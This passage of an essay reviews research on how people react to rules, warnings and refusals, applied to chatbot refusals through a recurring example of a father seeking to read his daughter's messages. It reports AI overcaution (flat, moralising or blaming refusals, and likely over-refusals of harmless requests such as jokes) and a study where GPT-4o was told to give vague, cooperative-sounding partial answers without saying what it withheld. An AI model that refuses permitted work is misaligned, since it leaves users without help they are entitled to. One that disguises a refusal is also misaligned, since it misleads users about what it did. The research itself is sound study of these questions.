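In most cases, people also reacted less strongly against a rule if they believed it would work. Schmelz and Bowles connect this with older psychological research on superfluous constraints, which found that people lose motivation when a restriction seems to serve no purpose. If so, a refusal should do most harm when it looks pointless, for instance when the father knows he could find the same instructions elsewhere in a minute. But the survey cannot show whether the belief shapes the reaction or the reaction shapes the belief, since a keen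 driver who hates car bans has a motive to believe that they don't work.

Heating and meat were exceptions. People disliked compulsion in these areas whether or not they thought the rule was effective, trusted public institutions or worried about the climate. Schmelz and Bowles think people react against rules that reach into the home or affect the body, and that argument cannot easily change this reaction. A father's dealings with his daughter are at least as private as home heating.

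They also tried to make the rules more appealing, either by stressing that free riders would be punished or by presenting emissions cuts as a shared moral duty. Neither approach had any real effect. This suggests that adding a line about ethics may not make a refusal easier to accept, although a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak test of whether reasons matter.

### When a ban is still worth it

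Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up on bans. They describe a model in which a ban damages people's values and still succeeds. A driver buys an electric car if

c_e − v < c_c

where c_e is the cost of an electric car, c_c is the cost of a conventional one, and v is the extra amount she would pay to protect the climate.

In an invented example, an electric car costs 130 and a conventional one 100, so only people with v above 30 buy electric. The city then bans conventional cars from the centre. Their owners now need taxis, which raises the cost of a conventional car to 125, but the ban also irritates everyone and lowers their v by 10. The condition for buying electric becomes 130 − (v − 10) < 125, so anyone whose v was originally above 15 now does so. As more people switch, charging stations spread and prices fall. If the electric car comes down to 105, the city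 can lift the ban and the same people will still prefer electric, even if their v never recovers. But if the ban had lowered everyone's v by 30, only people who started above 35 would have bought electric, fewer than with no ban.

The ban works in the first case because it makes the better option permanently cheaper. A refusal alone doesn't do this, because it leaves the father's other options unchanged. An assistant could improve them by helping him raise the subject with his daughter or set up monitoring that she knows about. Schmelz told Mother Jones that offering people alternatives also helps with climate rules.

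### Payments that did no damage

Some of the best evidence against crowding out also comes from vaccination. In 2021 researchers in Sweden offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) to have a first dose and offered 3,888 others nothing. The money raised uptake by 4 percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) then used national vaccination records and two later surveys to look for harmful side effects of the payment, in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*.

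The researchers found no harm from offering people money to get vaccinated. People who had been offered money were no less likely to have the second dose, which was unpaid, or to report having had a third. They felt as much moral obligation to get vaccinated as the others (the difference was 0.001 standard deviations), felt no more coerced, and gave as much of their own money to vaccination charities. Across 21 measures, the researchers could rule out even a small harm, defined as 0.2 standard deviations.

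Schneider and colleagues also gave about half of 3,062 Americans details of their own state's vaccination rewards, which most people had not heard of. Five days later, this group's sense of duty and trust in the state government were no lower than the other participants'. Neither experiment found reliable evidence of the opposite effect, known as crowding in.

*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that included nearly all 41,548 adults in the German city of Ravensburg and offered one person at each of half the addresses up to €40. The offer did not raise vaccination. Worryingly, among the other people at those addresses, who received no offer, 154 had a booster at the advertised events, compared with 199 in an equally large group at addresses where no one received an offer.

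That could mean seeing a neighbour paid to do the right thing puts people off doing it for nothing, or that people just waited for a quieter day. The whole gap arose at the first event, which had long queues, and it shrank to a difference that could be chance once the researchers counted later events. A wider review, *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, also found little sign that payments backfire.

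These trials are strong evidence against the idea that any outside incentive damages people's morals. The Swedish researchers measured real behaviour after the incentive had ended, in far more people than took part in most of the laboratory games. But a one-off payment doesn't restrict or accuse anyone, so the trials are more relevant to Titmuss's old worry about paying blood donors than to refusals. They also included few people who were strongly against vaccination.

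### Rules that people accept

People do come to accept some restrictions. Bowles and Schmelz pointed out to Mother Jones that seat-belt laws and smoking restrictions have become commonplace. Bowles thinks it helped that relatives were already nagging people to buckle up, so the law reinforced a request from someone they cared about.

The fall in plastic bag use under Ireland's bag tax is harder to attribute to a change in shoppers' values. Shoppers still have to pay the tax, so the fall cannot show how many would now refuse a free bag on principle.

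The mask results are more direct evidence of crowding in. In the 2022 survey, 923 people, nearly half of those asked, strongly believed that masks work. On average, they were more willing to wear one under an enforced rule than under a voluntary one. Germans had already lived under mask rules by then, so they knew what enforcement was like. Compulsion may have appealed to them because a mask mainly does good if other people wear one too.

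Time alone does not seem to make people more accepting of enforcement. Across four rounds of surveys over two years, the average reaction against enforced Covid measures stayed about equally strong. This is less hopeful than the earlier comparison of East and West Germans, in which people who grew up under tighter control minded it less.

### What people say and what they do

Nearly all the evidence against mandates comes from asking people how they would respond to a hypothetical one. Germany never made Covid vaccination compulsory for adults in general, so researchers could not compare people's answers about enforced vaccination with what they did. Answers about voluntary vaccination did match behaviour. In May 2021, 73 percent of respondents were willing to get vaccinated or had already had both doses, and by late July the same share of adults had received at least one dose. But this only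 shows that people could predict what they would do when the choice was theirs.

Schmelz and Bowles avoided asking whether people would obey because they assumed most Germans would say yes. Schmelz cites another survey in which the vast majority said they would comply with a mask mandate. A person counted as opposed to compulsory vaccination could therefore still get vaccinated and resent it. The surveys are better evidence about motivation than about behavior, and they cannot show whether the resentment would last after the rule ended.

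The answers may also exaggerate the loss of motivation. The question was about getting vaccinated oneself, but someone who wants the vaccine and dislikes the mandate can protest by choosing a lower number. *Attitudes on voluntary and mandatory vaccination against COVID-19*, a separate German survey, treats such people as a distinct group. Respondents heard both versions of the question, which might have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast, but Schmelz and Bowles got similar results for Covid rules when each person heard only one.

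The payment games give a reason for caution about imagined reactions, since students complained about a controlling boss in a questionnaire but reacted much more mildly in the game itself. Imagined reactions can also be too favourable. In an online survey that retold the Haifa story, people said that a fine would make them late less often and that they would go back to their old habits when it ended, but the real parents did neither.

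A German ban that did take effect provoked anger. In 2023 the government effectively outlawed new gas heating, with exemptions and subsidies, and opponents called the law the "heating hammer". The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Mother Jones that the government "basically fell" because people thought it was banning gas. Others would give different reasons for the government's fall, and voters who punish a government over a heating law may care about the climate as much as before.

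## Forbidden toys and prompts to reconsider: what lasts after a mild warning

In the German surveys on mandates, people only imagined being forced. In the 1960s, American psychologists actually forbade children to play with a toy, varied how severe the threatened punishment was, and checked weeks later whether the prohibition still had an effect.

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, left the room for ten minutes, and watched through a one-way mirror. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys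 home and never come back, and think the child "just a baby". Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half had the mild one first.

None of the children played with the forbidden toy under either threat, but when they ranked the toys again, their rankings differed depending on which threat they had received.

| What the experimenter did | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
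|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took the toy away (11 of them, later) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger had published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts clash, and they change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A child who wants a toy but leaves it alone needs a reason. A severe threat is reason enough, but a mild one is just strong enough to stop him and too weak to explain why he stopped, so he finds a further reason by deciding that the toy isn't so good after all. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

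To find out why so many children liked the toy more after a severe threat, Aronson and Carlsmith added a version in which the experimenter took the toy away without threatening anyone. The children still liked it more, perhaps because the experimenter had drawn attention to it or because they had grown bored with the other four toys. The severe threat by itself had therefore not made the toy more attractive, and the mild threat had counteracted a general tendency to like the toy more.

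This last version, in which the toy was taken away, is also the closest to a refusal. A child without the toy doesn't have to resist playing with it, so he has no restraint to explain to himself, and no child in that position came to like the toy less. Similarly, a father hasn't held back if an assistant withholds instructions for reading his daughter's messages. But if he knows he could still find them with a search engine and drops the idea anyway, he is more like a child under a mild threat, and some of the restraint is his own.

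### Six weeks later

A child can like a toy less without behaving differently, and in this experiment the change in liking may not have lasted. Of the 11 children who had the mild threat first, five still ranked the toy lower 45 days later, compared with two of the 11 who had the severe threat first. With so few children, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Jonathan Freedman studied later behaviour in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), an experiment the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes in his book *Influence*. Freedman showed boys aged seven to nine an expensive battery-powered robot and four duller toys. He told every boy that it was wrong to play with the robot. He told 22 of them that he would also be very angry and "have to do something about it", but did not threaten the other 22. Then he left the room for a few minutes. In each group, 21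 of the 22 boys left the robot alone.

About six weeks later a young woman took the boys back to the same room for a drawing test. She did not mention Freedman, and she let each boy play with anything he liked while she marked the test. Of the boys who played with a toy, 77 percent of those who had heard the severe threat chose the robot, compared with 33 percent of the others.

Freedman took away the control and then watched what the boys did, which most research on control does not do. All the boys had heard the same moral statement, so the statement alone cannot account for the difference. Adding a threat seems to have made the boys who heard it think about getting caught rather than about right and wrong. Cialdini concludes that the boys who heard no threat had come to believe they did not want to play with the robot.

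Children may come to like a toy less after a mild warning, but that isn't the same as believing that playing with it would be wrong. A boy who decides that a toy robot is boring needs no conscience to leave it alone, and he may change his mind when he sees a better one. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats might help children form values, such as a lower opinion of aggression, but they presented this as speculation and had measured only what children thought of toys.

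A mild warning also has to be strong enough to work at the time. Cialdini advises parents to give a reason that is just strong enough, and admits that the right amount differs from child to child. *Behavioral Compliance and Devaluation of the Forbidden Object* (Biaggio and Rodrigues, 1971) reports an experiment with schoolchildren in Rio de Janeiro. Mild and severe threats worked equally well when the children were likely to be caught, but when they were unlikely to be caught, 80 percent obeyed a severe threat and only 45 percent a mild one.

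If the theory is right, children who disobey also have something to justify, and the easiest way to do that is to decide that the rule was silly. Similarly, a father who reads a warning about his daughter's trust and installs the spying app anyway could talk himself into thinking that her privacy never mattered much. So a warning might weaken the motives of people who ignore it, even if it strengthens them in people who heed it. Neither toy experiment could test this, because almost every child obeyed.

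### Is the explanation right?

Other theories can explain some of the same results. One is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. It holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, as an observer would. A child notices that he left the toy alone although hardly anything was stopping him, and concludes that he can't want it very much. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* explains Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment this way. This account doesn't involve discomfort, but the practical advice is the same, because a heavy threat would again give the child another explanation for his behaviour.

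Reactance leads to a different prediction. *Psychological reactance*, a page from an introductory psychology text, points out that reactance should make a forbidden toy more attractive. The children did like the toy more after a severe threat, but their liking rose just as much when the experimenter took the toy away without forbidding it. Reactance could still have played a part in both cases, because taking a toy away also limits a child's freedom.

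Evidence from adults is thin. Gire and Williams (2007), in *Dissonance and the Honor System*, studied how the threat of punishment affected whether students picked up money they had found. Students at a military college with a strict honour code were very hesitant to do so. Matz (2008), in *It Is a Threat, But Is It Dissonance?*, questioned whether dissonance explains this. An obvious alternative explanation is that people who choose a military college may differ from other students before any threat is made.

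The best recent test concerns a related effect called induced compliance. In the standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and some are first told that they can refuse. Those who feel free to refuse should need an inner reason for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further towards the essay's position. The logic is the same as with the mild threat, except that the person does something unwelcome instead of giving up something pleasant.

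Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most wrote in favour of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees at their own university. Students reminded that they could refuse felt freer than those simply told to write (6.5 versus 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but their opinions did not change by more. Both groups moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards the view they had defended, which was further than students who had written about something neutral.

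Some critics replied that 4.4 is close to the middle of the scale, so even the students without an explicit choice felt fairly free and may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher figures for that group and still counted as support for the theory. Another reanalysis found that students who felt freer changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. People with strong opinions may feel more pressure when they write against them and may also be less likely to change their minds.

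They do not think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, take the same view in their teaching chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* and call for better methods. But the review by Sleegers and colleagues also shows that the older evidence was weak, since most of the earlier essay experiments had between 10 and 25 people in each condition. The toy experiments were about that size, and nobody has yet repeated them on a scale close to that of the 2024 test.

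The toy results are interesting, but they are not a sound basis for a theory of guardrails. In the multi-laboratory test, writing out arguments changed people's opinions whether or not they felt they had a choice, perhaps because they persuaded themselves. If so, an assistant that asks the father how his daughter would see the plan might affect him more than one that stresses that the decision is his.

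### Asking people to reconsider a post

Warnings on social media are closer to what an assistant does. Twitter, now X, tested an ethical nudge, a prompt that asked users to reconsider when its software flagged their draft tweet as offensive. Users could then delete the tweet, change it or post it as it was.

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested this prompt in a randomised experiment. Out of every 100 prompted tweets, users posted 69 unchanged, revised 22 and deleted 9. Many of the revisions left the tweet about as offensive as before. Users who could receive prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than users who could not.

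Some of that reduction came from later tweets. After seeing a prompt, people wrote fewer offensive tweets, and the tweets that had triggered prompts also drew fewer offensive replies. Twitter had reported in a 2021 blog post, *Tweeting with Consideration*, that people wrote 11 percent fewer offensive replies on average after a single prompt. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because someone who has just written something vicious is probably angrier than usual and would calm down anyway. The randomised comparison accounts for this because users in the control group calm down too.

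This is encouraging, because a prompt that caused reactance should have made later tweets worse. But the prompts continued, so users who had seen one may have toned down later tweets just to avoid another. At Twitter's scale, software also has to count the offensive tweets, so users who learned which words triggered the prompt would seem to have improved even if they were only being offensive in subtler ways. The experiment shows that a mild warning can affect later behaviour, but not that anyone's values changed.

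### Explaining a removal

Reddit hosts thousands of discussion communities, where volunteer moderators delete posts that break their community's rules. A removal is more like a refusal than Twitter's prompt is, because the user has no choice. Moderators sometimes explain a removal but often don't, so researchers can compare what users do next with and without an explanation.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. If that holds for chatbots, an explanation can be useful even when it doesn't come from a person.

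These results are observational. Moderators choose whom to write to, and they may make more effort with a newcomer who has plainly misunderstood a rule than with a troll. The newcomer would have behaved better afterwards anyway. The researchers used statistical controls, but these can adjust only for recorded differences. Post removals also reflect what moderators objected to, and moderators were active throughout, so the study cannot show how people would behave if a community stopped enforcing its rules.

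*Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, suggests why giving reasons might help. More than a third did not understand why their post had been removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair, though again moderators had not given explanations at random.

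Experimental evidence supports a simpler measure, telling people the rules in advance. In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, Matias (2019) randomly added a notice of the rules to some of 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community. Newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules where the notice appeared, and more of them joined in. Nobody had done anything wrong yet, so nobody had a reason to feel accused. But the notice stayed at the top of the page while people wrote, and Matias did not test whether they remembered it elsewhere.

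Much of what these users learned was probably local custom, such as how to word a title. Someone can learn that a community bans a certain kind of post without coming to think it's wrong to post it. The father, by contrast, most likely already knows that spying on people is frowned upon. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether chatbot users respond better to refusals that give reasons.

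### Moral reminders and honesty pledges

An assistant might also remind people of what they already believe. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, start from the idea that people absorb their society's norms and feel worse about themselves when they break them. If so, a reminder of those norms should reduce cheating even when nobody can be caught. In their best-known experiment, students solved number puzzles, reported their own scores and received money for each correct answer. Students who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed on average 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than students who had recalled ten books.

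The result did not replicate. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 repetitions of the experiment, with 4,674 participants in total. Those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that is in the opposite direction from the original result and could be due to chance. Some of the researchers who first reported a similar effect, that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards, could not reproduce it either (*Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). The journal later retracted the original paper on signing because of fabricated data.

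Pledges do better than reminders. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 oaths with no oath. Its 21,506 British and American participants played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly raised the share of tax paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no reliable effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so a developer who writes an ethical reminder by intuition has about an even chance of writing one that doesn't work.

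It is not certain why an oath should work where the Ten Commandments failed. An oath concerns what the person is about to do, and it requires a commitment, not just thinking about morality. Either difference could matter, and an ethical sentence at the end of a chatbot's answer usually requires no commitment from the user.

In the cheating and tax experiments, people made their choice shortly after the reminder or oath, so the results show whether a prompt works right away but not whether it still works a week later. Of the experiments on mild warnings described here, only Freedman's lifted the restriction and then observed what people did.

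### When warnings become noise

Aronson and Carlsmith thought a single mild threat was too small an event to change a child for good, and that lasting effects would need mild threats over a long period. Research on computer security suggests a problem with repetition, since people stop noticing warnings they see again and again.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to security warnings over five working days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

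Whether people heed a warning depends on more than how often they see it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past about a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but 70 percent of those about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which gives people a good reason to ignore them. The warning's design also matters, since Mozilla Firefox users clicked past only a third of certificate warnings.

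These warnings are about a user's own safety, and moral warnings may lose their effect faster or more slowly. Still, assistants face a similar risk. If the father has already read privacy warnings when he asked how to share a family calendar and how to find a lost phone, he will probably skip the one about his daughter.

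## How users read a chatbot's refusal

Reddit users seemed to behave better when moderators explained why they had removed a post, but moderators chose who got an explanation, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. Researchers who study chatbots can write the refusals themselves and compare people's reactions. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial. People found a brief denial without a reason more frustrating and less appropriate than one that gave information or suggested an alternative.

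### Five replies to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that also varied the user's intentions. Each of 480 people in the United States asked chatbots eight questions, for a total of 3,840 request-reply pairs. The questions looked harmless, and a short text gave participants a motive for asking each one, benign for four questions and malicious for the other four. For example, a participant asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be told that they were helping a relative who had deleted family messages by accident, or that they wanted to expose someone else's private conversations.

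OpenAI's GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, and partial compliance that gave general information without usable details. Some participants got full answers to their benign questions and refusals to their malicious ones, as they would from a perfect guardrail. The others got the reverse. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, and the table shows how much each kind of refusal changed the ratings compared with a full answer.

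| Reply | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 |
| Redirection | +2.27 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Refusal with a reason | +2.31 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Flat refusal | +2.85 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 |

Partial compliance worsened users' ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did on all four scales. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more open and somewhat more ethical, but reduced frustration only a little.

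The user's motive hardly seemed to affect how ethically appropriate people found a reply. The kind of reply explained 22 percent of the variation in their judgments, and the motive explained 0.04 percent. The second figure slightly understates the motive's influence, because a bad motive should make a refusal look better and a full answer look worse, and these effects cancel out. But whether the reply suited the motive still explained only 1.3 percent.

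People playing someone with bad intentions still rated a full answer about 1.7 points more ethical than a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues infer that a model's behaviour shapes what users believe it ought to do. If so, this supports the worry that users take an assistant's agreement as moral approval. However, the questions included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. A full answer to those barely helps someone with bad intentions, and a flat refusal looks absurd whoever is asking. The father who wants to read his daughter's messages, by contrast, needs the instructions to carry out his plan.

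### Refusals that users may not notice

To produce partial compliance, the researchers in this study told GPT-4o to sound cooperative while staying vague, and never to mention that it was leaving anything out. Participants rated these replies only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a flat refusal. So some participants may not have realised that the chatbot was refusing.

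Someone who doesn't notice a refusal won't resent it, but he also gets no sign that his plan might be wrong. If the father receives a few vague remarks about phone software, he will probably conclude that the assistant isn't much good and look elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version in which the assistant gives general advice and says what it is leaving out, so their results don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the refusal were open.

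Zheng and colleagues also checked whether real models use partial compliance. The nine language models they tested used it less than other kinds of refusal, and least of all when the prompt revealed a malicious motive. One reason may be the reward models that developers use to score replies during training. Of the six tested, including GPT-4o used as a judge, many often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. All these models are now old, and newer training methods are designed to produce "safe completions", which give whatever help is safe.

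### When the suspicion is correct

Zheng and colleagues report that users with malicious motives reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than benign users did to a mistaken one. Schnedler and Vadovic's payment games suggest the opposite, because few people in them reacted badly to a restriction with a visible purpose, and the purpose of a refusal should be clearer to a user who means harm. Zheng's result would still not be very surprising, since a person with a bad plan wants the information as much as anyone and may dislike being found out.

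But their own figures mostly point the other way. Their regression has separate terms for the reply, the motive, the combination of the two, and whether the reply suited the motive. Anyone who knows the motive and the reply also knows whether they match, so the separate terms have no fixed meaning and only their sums can be interpreted. For a flat refusal, the rise in frustration over a benign user who got a full answer is

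malicious user, rightly refused: 2.58 − 0.34 + 0.54 = 2.78

benign user, wrongly refused: 2.58 + 0.69 = 3.27

By the same calculation, ethical appropriateness fell by 1.97 points for the malicious user and 3.05 for the benign one. Refusals that gave a reason showed the same pattern, while partial compliance frustrated both groups about equally.

On these figures, people resent a refusal somewhat less when it is deserved, but most of the resentment remains. The half-point gap in frustration is small beside the 2.78 points that even a deserved refusal added. The study also included no real wrongdoers. A participant who pretends to want to blackmail someone has no actual plan to defend or be ashamed of, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in their roles. The father thinks his reasons are good, so he would probably react as the benign users did, even if the assistant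 were right to refuse him.

### Wording that blames the user

A refusal can also offend by what it implies about the person who asked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the replies using a scheme based on research into how people refuse each other. The models refused 77 percent of the time. The table lists the reasons they gave, with invented examples based on the father's case.

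| Reason given | Share of refusals | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "Secretly reading your daughter's messages would violate her trust." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Company policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to explain hidden monitoring." |
| Inability | 1% | "I have no way to connect to her phone." |

Li and colleagues point out that a reply about guidelines puts the responsibility on the company, while a reply about ethics puts it on the request, and therefore on the person who made it. The reply about ethics is the most likely to offend the father, but it is also the only one that could change his mind, because it gives him a reason he could adopt as his own.

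How users read a refusal depends heavily on how the chatbot words its moral reason. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that chatbots tend to apologise first and then tell users what is "important" and "not appropriate". A chatbot might tell a father, for example, "I'm sorry, but it's important to respect your daughter's privacy." This implies that he hadn't thought of her privacy or didn't care, and it treats the matter as settled before he has explained anything. "She may stop trusting you if she finds out" makes much the same point without suggesting that he is a bad father.

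Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90 percent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in 4 percent or fewer by early 2026. No model hedged its refusals. More than half of the refusals included an offer to help with something else, and 39 percent included some safer help.

Even a sympathetic refusal can sound like an accusation. Some models responded to violent requests by telling users to seek help for their urges, which treats the request as a symptom of illness. The father might read, "If you're struggling with a need to control your family, a counsellor can help." About 40 percent of refusals on suicide and self-harm condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who may already be ashamed.

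Li and colleagues chose requests that a safety filter had labelled unsafe, and condemning a request for help with a stabbing is not rude. They also studied the models' replies and did not ask users how the replies made them feel.

### How people vote on refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, see replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time.

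People voted for technical refusals more often than ethical ones, though neither gives them an answer, so wanting an answer may not fully explain the votes against ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that people mind an ethical refusal more because it seems to judge them. This fits the payment games, where people minded a minimum less when it came from the rules. But the votes may also depend on what the rival model can offer. If no model can give the live price of gold, one that admits this may beat one that makes up a price, whereas a model that refuses to tell a tasteless joke may lose to one that tells it.

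The votes also suggest that refusals do slightly better when they seem legitimate. Among requests that models refused on ethical grounds, the refusal won 11 percent of the time if a separate filter had flagged the request as sensitive and 7 percent if it had not. For requests about illegal activity, it won 15 percent of the time. Some of that difference may arise because the rival model also refused. The filter had not flagged 70 percent of the refused requests. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of them may have been over-refusals.

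Replies that raised an ethical concern but still did the task fared much better, winning 38 percent of all their comparisons and 27 percent of those against an ordinary reply. Users of the site seem to tolerate an ethical comment fairly well if they also get what they asked for. Longer refusals also did better than short ones, perhaps because they more often contained a reason or an alternative.

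### Advice that sounds like an order

An assistant that leaves the choice open can still make people feel pushed. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured reactance in 158 people who each role-played two conversations with a chatbot that advised against their plans. One plan went against their own health, sleep or savings, and the other went against the public good, such as flying to see a relative.

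One group got direct orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." Another got polite suggestions that left the decision to them. For a third group, the chatbot used a disapproving phrase and then corrected it, as if asking the father, "So you want to spy on, sorry, keep an eye on your daughter?"

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Slip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message made me angry | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
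| It threatened my freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| It was persuasive | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Polite messages made people feel less angry and less threatened, and people found them the most persuasive. Direct advice about the public good angered people slightly more than direct advice about themselves, but that difference could be due to chance. Reactance was mild throughout, since people rated their anger well below the middle of the scale even after direct orders.

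Participants also found the polite messages unsurprising and sometimes boring. Repeated warnings lose people's attention anyway, so the polite style, which offends least, may also be the easiest to ignore.

The scenarios made persuasion easier than usual because participants read that they had already decided to eat better or fly less. The chatbot was only encouraging them to follow through, whereas the father has made no such decision. The chatbot also didn't withhold anything, so the study tested nudges rather than refusals.

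### Refusals to people who want support

Role-play cannot show what a refusal is like for someone who badly wants help. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves.

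Several interviewees described shame or a sense of betrayal. One told a chatbot that a single drink now made them much more tired than when they were young, and it replied that it could not give medical advice and that they should see a doctor. This person felt infantilised and began to wonder what would happen to the information they had shared. Another felt betrayed when a chatbot would not help in an online quarrel, even though they knew it was only a machine following safety rules.

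One user had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which they called "camouflaged", because with a blunt refusal they at least knew that something they had written had triggered it. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests a risk in the disguised partial compliance that did so well in Zheng and colleagues' study. Participants in that study saw each kind of refusal once. People who talk to an assistant every day may learn to recognise the evasions and then trust its other answers less.

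The same user liked a companion app that apologised, when difficult subjects came up, that it was still learning to talk about them. Like the technical refusals on Chatbot Arena, this puts the blame on the system rather than the user. But if the real reason is a company rule, the reply is misleading and gives the user no reason to think about.

Users and clinicians wanted chatbots to find out more before refusing. One clinician said she would ask a person who wanted to know where to buy methamphetamine what they hoped to get from it, since a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in return for the drug. Asking the father what has worried him would give him a chance to mention a stranger who is pressing his daughter to meet. He would also have to put his reasons into words, which a flat refusal doesn't require. The study didn't test whether such questions help.

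The interviews are useful for identifying possible reactions, but they are a poor guide to how common those reactions are. People with a strong grievance may have been more likely to volunteer, and the researchers drew their example cases from news reports and online forums, where people mostly post bad experiences. In the survey, the two groups rated the likely long-term effects of the refusals they read about as roughly neutral, and better than the short-term effects.

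### What users do next

Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed came to accept a refusal. One had been furious when ChatGPT told him to get professional help but later decided it had been right. Another person went to a rival chatbot. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, likewise argue that refusals can affect which models people choose and whether they make risky requests at all.

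Switching to another assistant can get a user around a refusal, and it may also change how the user interprets that refusal. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked several models to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues. The systems refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of it, differed in what they refused, and sometimes changed without announcement. If one assistant refuses a request and another helps, the user can easily conclude that the refusal reflected a company's preference rather than a moral objection.

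These studies measure perceptions and preferences, mostly within minutes of the reply, so they don't show whether a refusal makes anyone more or less moral. A limited search, mainly of papers from 2025 onwards, found no experiment that measured users' moral conduct or reasoning after a chatbot refused them, though it did not cover research on robots that refuse unethical commands. The closest result is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which found that people's moral judgments were still different two weeks after a short conversation, but that chatbot was trying to persuade them, not refusing a request.

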